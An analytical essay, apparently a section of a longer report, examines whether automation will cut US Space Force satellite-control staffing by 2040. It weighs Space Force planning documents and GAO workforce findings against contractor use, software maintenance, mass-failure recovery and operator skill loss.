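On 15 April 2026 the Space Force released *Future Operating Environment 2040*, which describes the threats and technology it expects, and *Objective Force 2040*, which lists the satellites, units and people it thinks it will need. Gen. Chance Saltzman, then the Chief of Space Operations, asked readers to debate the documents' assumptions. "We will certainly get some things wrong," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Lays Out Vision For What It Thinks It Needs*.

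*Objective Force* says that satellite control units could see a "net decrease in dedicated personnel" as automated services take over some of their duties, according to Defense One's *Space Force's 2040 vision*. This is a weaker claim than saying satellites will need no operators. "Dedicated" may exclude people who control satellites as part of another job, and a "net" decrease allows for new posts that offset some of the cuts.

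The same document calls for doubling the size of the Space Force over ten years. Breaking Defense's *Space Force 2040* (2026) put the total in April at 15,094 people, 10,198 of them military. *US Space Force to add 10,000 guardians in next 5 years* (Stassis, 2026) reported that by September the service wanted to double its uniformed ranks in five years by adding about 10,000 people. Even if automation removed 1,000 satellite-control jobs, it would offset less than a tenth of the increase in the April plan.

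*Future Operating Environment* also predicts that the number of US satellites will grow from 7,291 in 2025 to 30,246 in 2040. Breaking Defense describes these as government satellites, while Defense One includes commercial ones in the 2040 total. Defense One's description must be right, since Starlink alone had roughly 7,000 satellites in early 2025. Companies will control most of the satellites, so the ratio of Guardians to satellites is meaningless.

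Much of the new work is outside satellite control. *Objective Force* projects about 30 percent more staff for tracking objects in space, according to Military Times' *Space Force's 15-year vision calls for more personnel, simulators and survivability* (2026). It also calls for new squadrons for targeting, command and assessing battle damage, and a second navigation warfare squadron with its own operations centre. Harper's *Space Force aims to beef up guardian presence for Centcom* (2026) reports that leaders want more Guardians at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in each region. GAO's *Space Force* (2026), an audit of the service's workforce, found that the Space Force's units at these commands had fewer than half the people they required in fiscal 2025.

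Automation could succeed without reducing the payroll. Colorado Politics' *Space Force should measure workforce needs* (2026) reports that Gen. Greg Gagnon, who heads Combat Forces Command, said his units needed their people for essential missions, so he could not send them to work alongside the other services. If software freed some of them, the benefit would be more staff at the other services' headquarters rather than lower pay costs.

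It may also be impossible to tell how much labour automation has saved. GAO found that the Space Force has no consistent way to work out how many people it needs. In fiscal 2025 the Space Force had assigned 13,506 people to about 18,000 required posts, a shortfall of 25 percent, and some of the requirements were out of date. If a squadron is supposed to have 100 people but has 75, software that does the work of 25 fills the gap without reducing the number of staff.

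Air Force analysts recently studied a few units in detail and reduced the staffing requirement for the 53rd Space Operations Squadron from 363 people to 315 and for the 5th Space Warning Squadron from 154 to 126. They raised the requirement for the 64th Cyberspace Squadron from 104 to 154, which offset about two-thirds of those cuts. GAO does not attribute the two decreases to automation, so they are weak evidence that automation saves operators. The increase is consistent with commanders' reports to GAO of a critical shortage of cyber expertise.

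Contractors also make the savings harder to count. The Space Force estimates that it used the equivalent of 17,100 full-time contractors in fiscal 2025, more than its 15,392 Guardians and 63 percent more than in 2021. Officials calculate this figure by dividing spending on contracts by estimated working hours, and GAO found that they do not accurately track what the contractors do. If a new program replaced ten uniformed operators but needed six contractors to maintain it, the net saving would be four people.

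### Work that moves to someone else

In 1981 Pivirotto concluded that the number of staff controlling a DSCS III satellite's bus could "conceivably" fall to zero. One way was to build a Level 5 satellite and test it so thoroughly that nobody needed to watch it. The other was to give some of the control work to the crews who managed the payload, though she warned that this might overload them. A force could claim to have eliminated its bus controllers in either case, but in the second, payload crews would still be doing some of their work.

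The 53rd Space Operations Squadron, which has 315 posts, manages the payloads of the Wideband Global Satcom satellites, the successors to DSCS III. Making the bus fully autonomous would not remove the need for those posts, because the staff deal with interference and plan who may use the satellites. If the squadron also had to watch the buses, and this required one more round-the-clock seat, it would need another 5.4 people.

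Pivirotto also saw a trade-off between testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. A force that tests less has to keep more people watching, but the cost of proving that a satellite can run for months may offset some years of savings on controllers. Testing is more worthwhile for a large batch of identical satellites than for a single one. If testing took 50 person-years and each satellite then needed one fewer person, the labor saved would equal the labor spent on testing after one year with 50 satellites, or after 50 years with one.

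The savings are similarly small if people don't trust the software. Dave Prakash, who works on AI governance at the consulting firm Booz Allen, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine that autonomy saves no labour if Guardians have to repeat the process by hand to check the result. If a task takes 20 minutes by hand and checking the software's answer takes 15, checking every answer saves 25 percent of the time, while checking one in ten saves 92.5 percent. Operators need a record of reliable results before they can safely check only one in ten, so the largest savings will probably come years after a system enters service.

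### Software upkeep and bad days

Automation also needs maintenance. If each of Iridium's 600 programs took two days a year to update and test, the total would be 1,200 working days, or a year's work for nearly six people. That is more than the about four people left doing the routine planning and orbit work. Each new type of satellite adds to the task, and programs become outdated as the systems around them change. Planet has had to move its SkySats from their original fault-recovery software to newer tools because the old software could not support its growing mix of satellites.

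Pizzuto and Ziegler cite earlier work in which staffing falls as a constellation matures, then rises slightly because ageing satellites need more frequent health checks and repairs.

Rare failures are harder to staff for than routine work, because they can affect many satellites at once. Suppose a software error puts all 300 satellites of a constellation into safe mode, and each recovery takes one person two hours. The 600 hours of work would occupy a crew of 17 for about a day and a half. A crew of three would need more than eight days, even if it did nothing else.

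The end of a long outage would create a similar peak, because the crew would have to take back control of every satellite step by step. Some of the control staff might have died in the attack that caused the outage. On-board autonomy would let most satellites keep running until the crew reached them, which is another reason it suits small crews better than ground automation does.

Part-time staff could help in such an emergency. The Space Force is absorbing about 1,160 part-time members of the Air Force Reserve and National Guard, according to GAO, but officials told GAO that the part-time jobs would focus on specialist work such as mission support, training and headquarters duties. A reserve of satellite controllers would also need regular practice on current software.

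### Operators who seldom intervene

A controller who handles an alarm on every shift gets about 200 chances a year to practise. If software handles 99 percent of those alarms, the controller gets about two a year, or six in a three-year posting, and these are likely to be the hardest ones because the software has dealt with the rest. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". People lose skills they don't use, yet designers rely on them to take over when the machine fails.

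Published measurements of skill loss among satellite operators are hard to find, so it is uncertain how large the problem is. Skill loss would probably matter most in rare emergencies, such as when a satellite tumbles or its fault protection misdiagnoses a fault.

Smaller crews also train fewer future commanders and engineers. Gagnon argued that the Space Force needs "more mass" to produce the experienced Guardians whom other headquarters want. Shift work at a control centre is one way to gain that experience, and a constellation with 16 controllers will give it to far fewer people than one with 92.

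*Objective Force* calls for large investments in simulators, including ones that train missile-warning crews to identify threats. It also says the service should study whether simulated training is enough, Military Times reported. A simulator can give a controller a difficult fault every month instead of twice a year. But its designers have to think of each fault first, and the failures that reach a human will often be ones nobody anticipated.

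Crews can also practise on working satellites by turning off the ground automation for a shift and running the contacts by hand. One such shift a month would take up about 6 percent of each controller's working time, a small share given that the crew may one day have to recover a whole constellation.
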